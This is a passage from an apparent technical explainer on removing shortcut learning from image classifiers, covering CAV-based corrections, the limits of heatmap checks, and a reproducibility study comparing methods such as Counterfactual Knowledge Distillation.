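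A tilted CAV causes similar damage, because the correction then removes part of some other feature. To see what a CAV represents, Pahde and colleagues looked at pictures for the neurons with the largest weights in it. They did this for a timestamp they had added to photographs of skin lesions. The neurons in their pattern-based CAV mostly responded to the timestamp, while those in the usual kind of CAV also responded to unrelated features. A user could make this quick check before changing a network.

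A corrected network also needs a test that does not rely on heatmaps. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that people can alter a network so that its heatmaps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. Training a network to keep its heatmaps away from a tag may therefore change the heatmaps without removing the shortcut. Adding the tag to pictures of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari, would show whether the correction worked.

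*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections under conditions meant to resemble medical work, with few images and a shortcut that almost always matched the label. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. The explanation-based methods included the projective correction and another CAV-based method, which penalises a network for being sensitive to the shortcut's direction.

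Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistently effective method, makes small changes to a picture until the network's answer changes, then adds such pictures to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. It requires neither LRP nor a CAV. The other methods require someone to know which training pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to identify them, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the usual pattern. The validation pictures contained equally few exceptions, so it was hard to tell which settings had produced the best correction.
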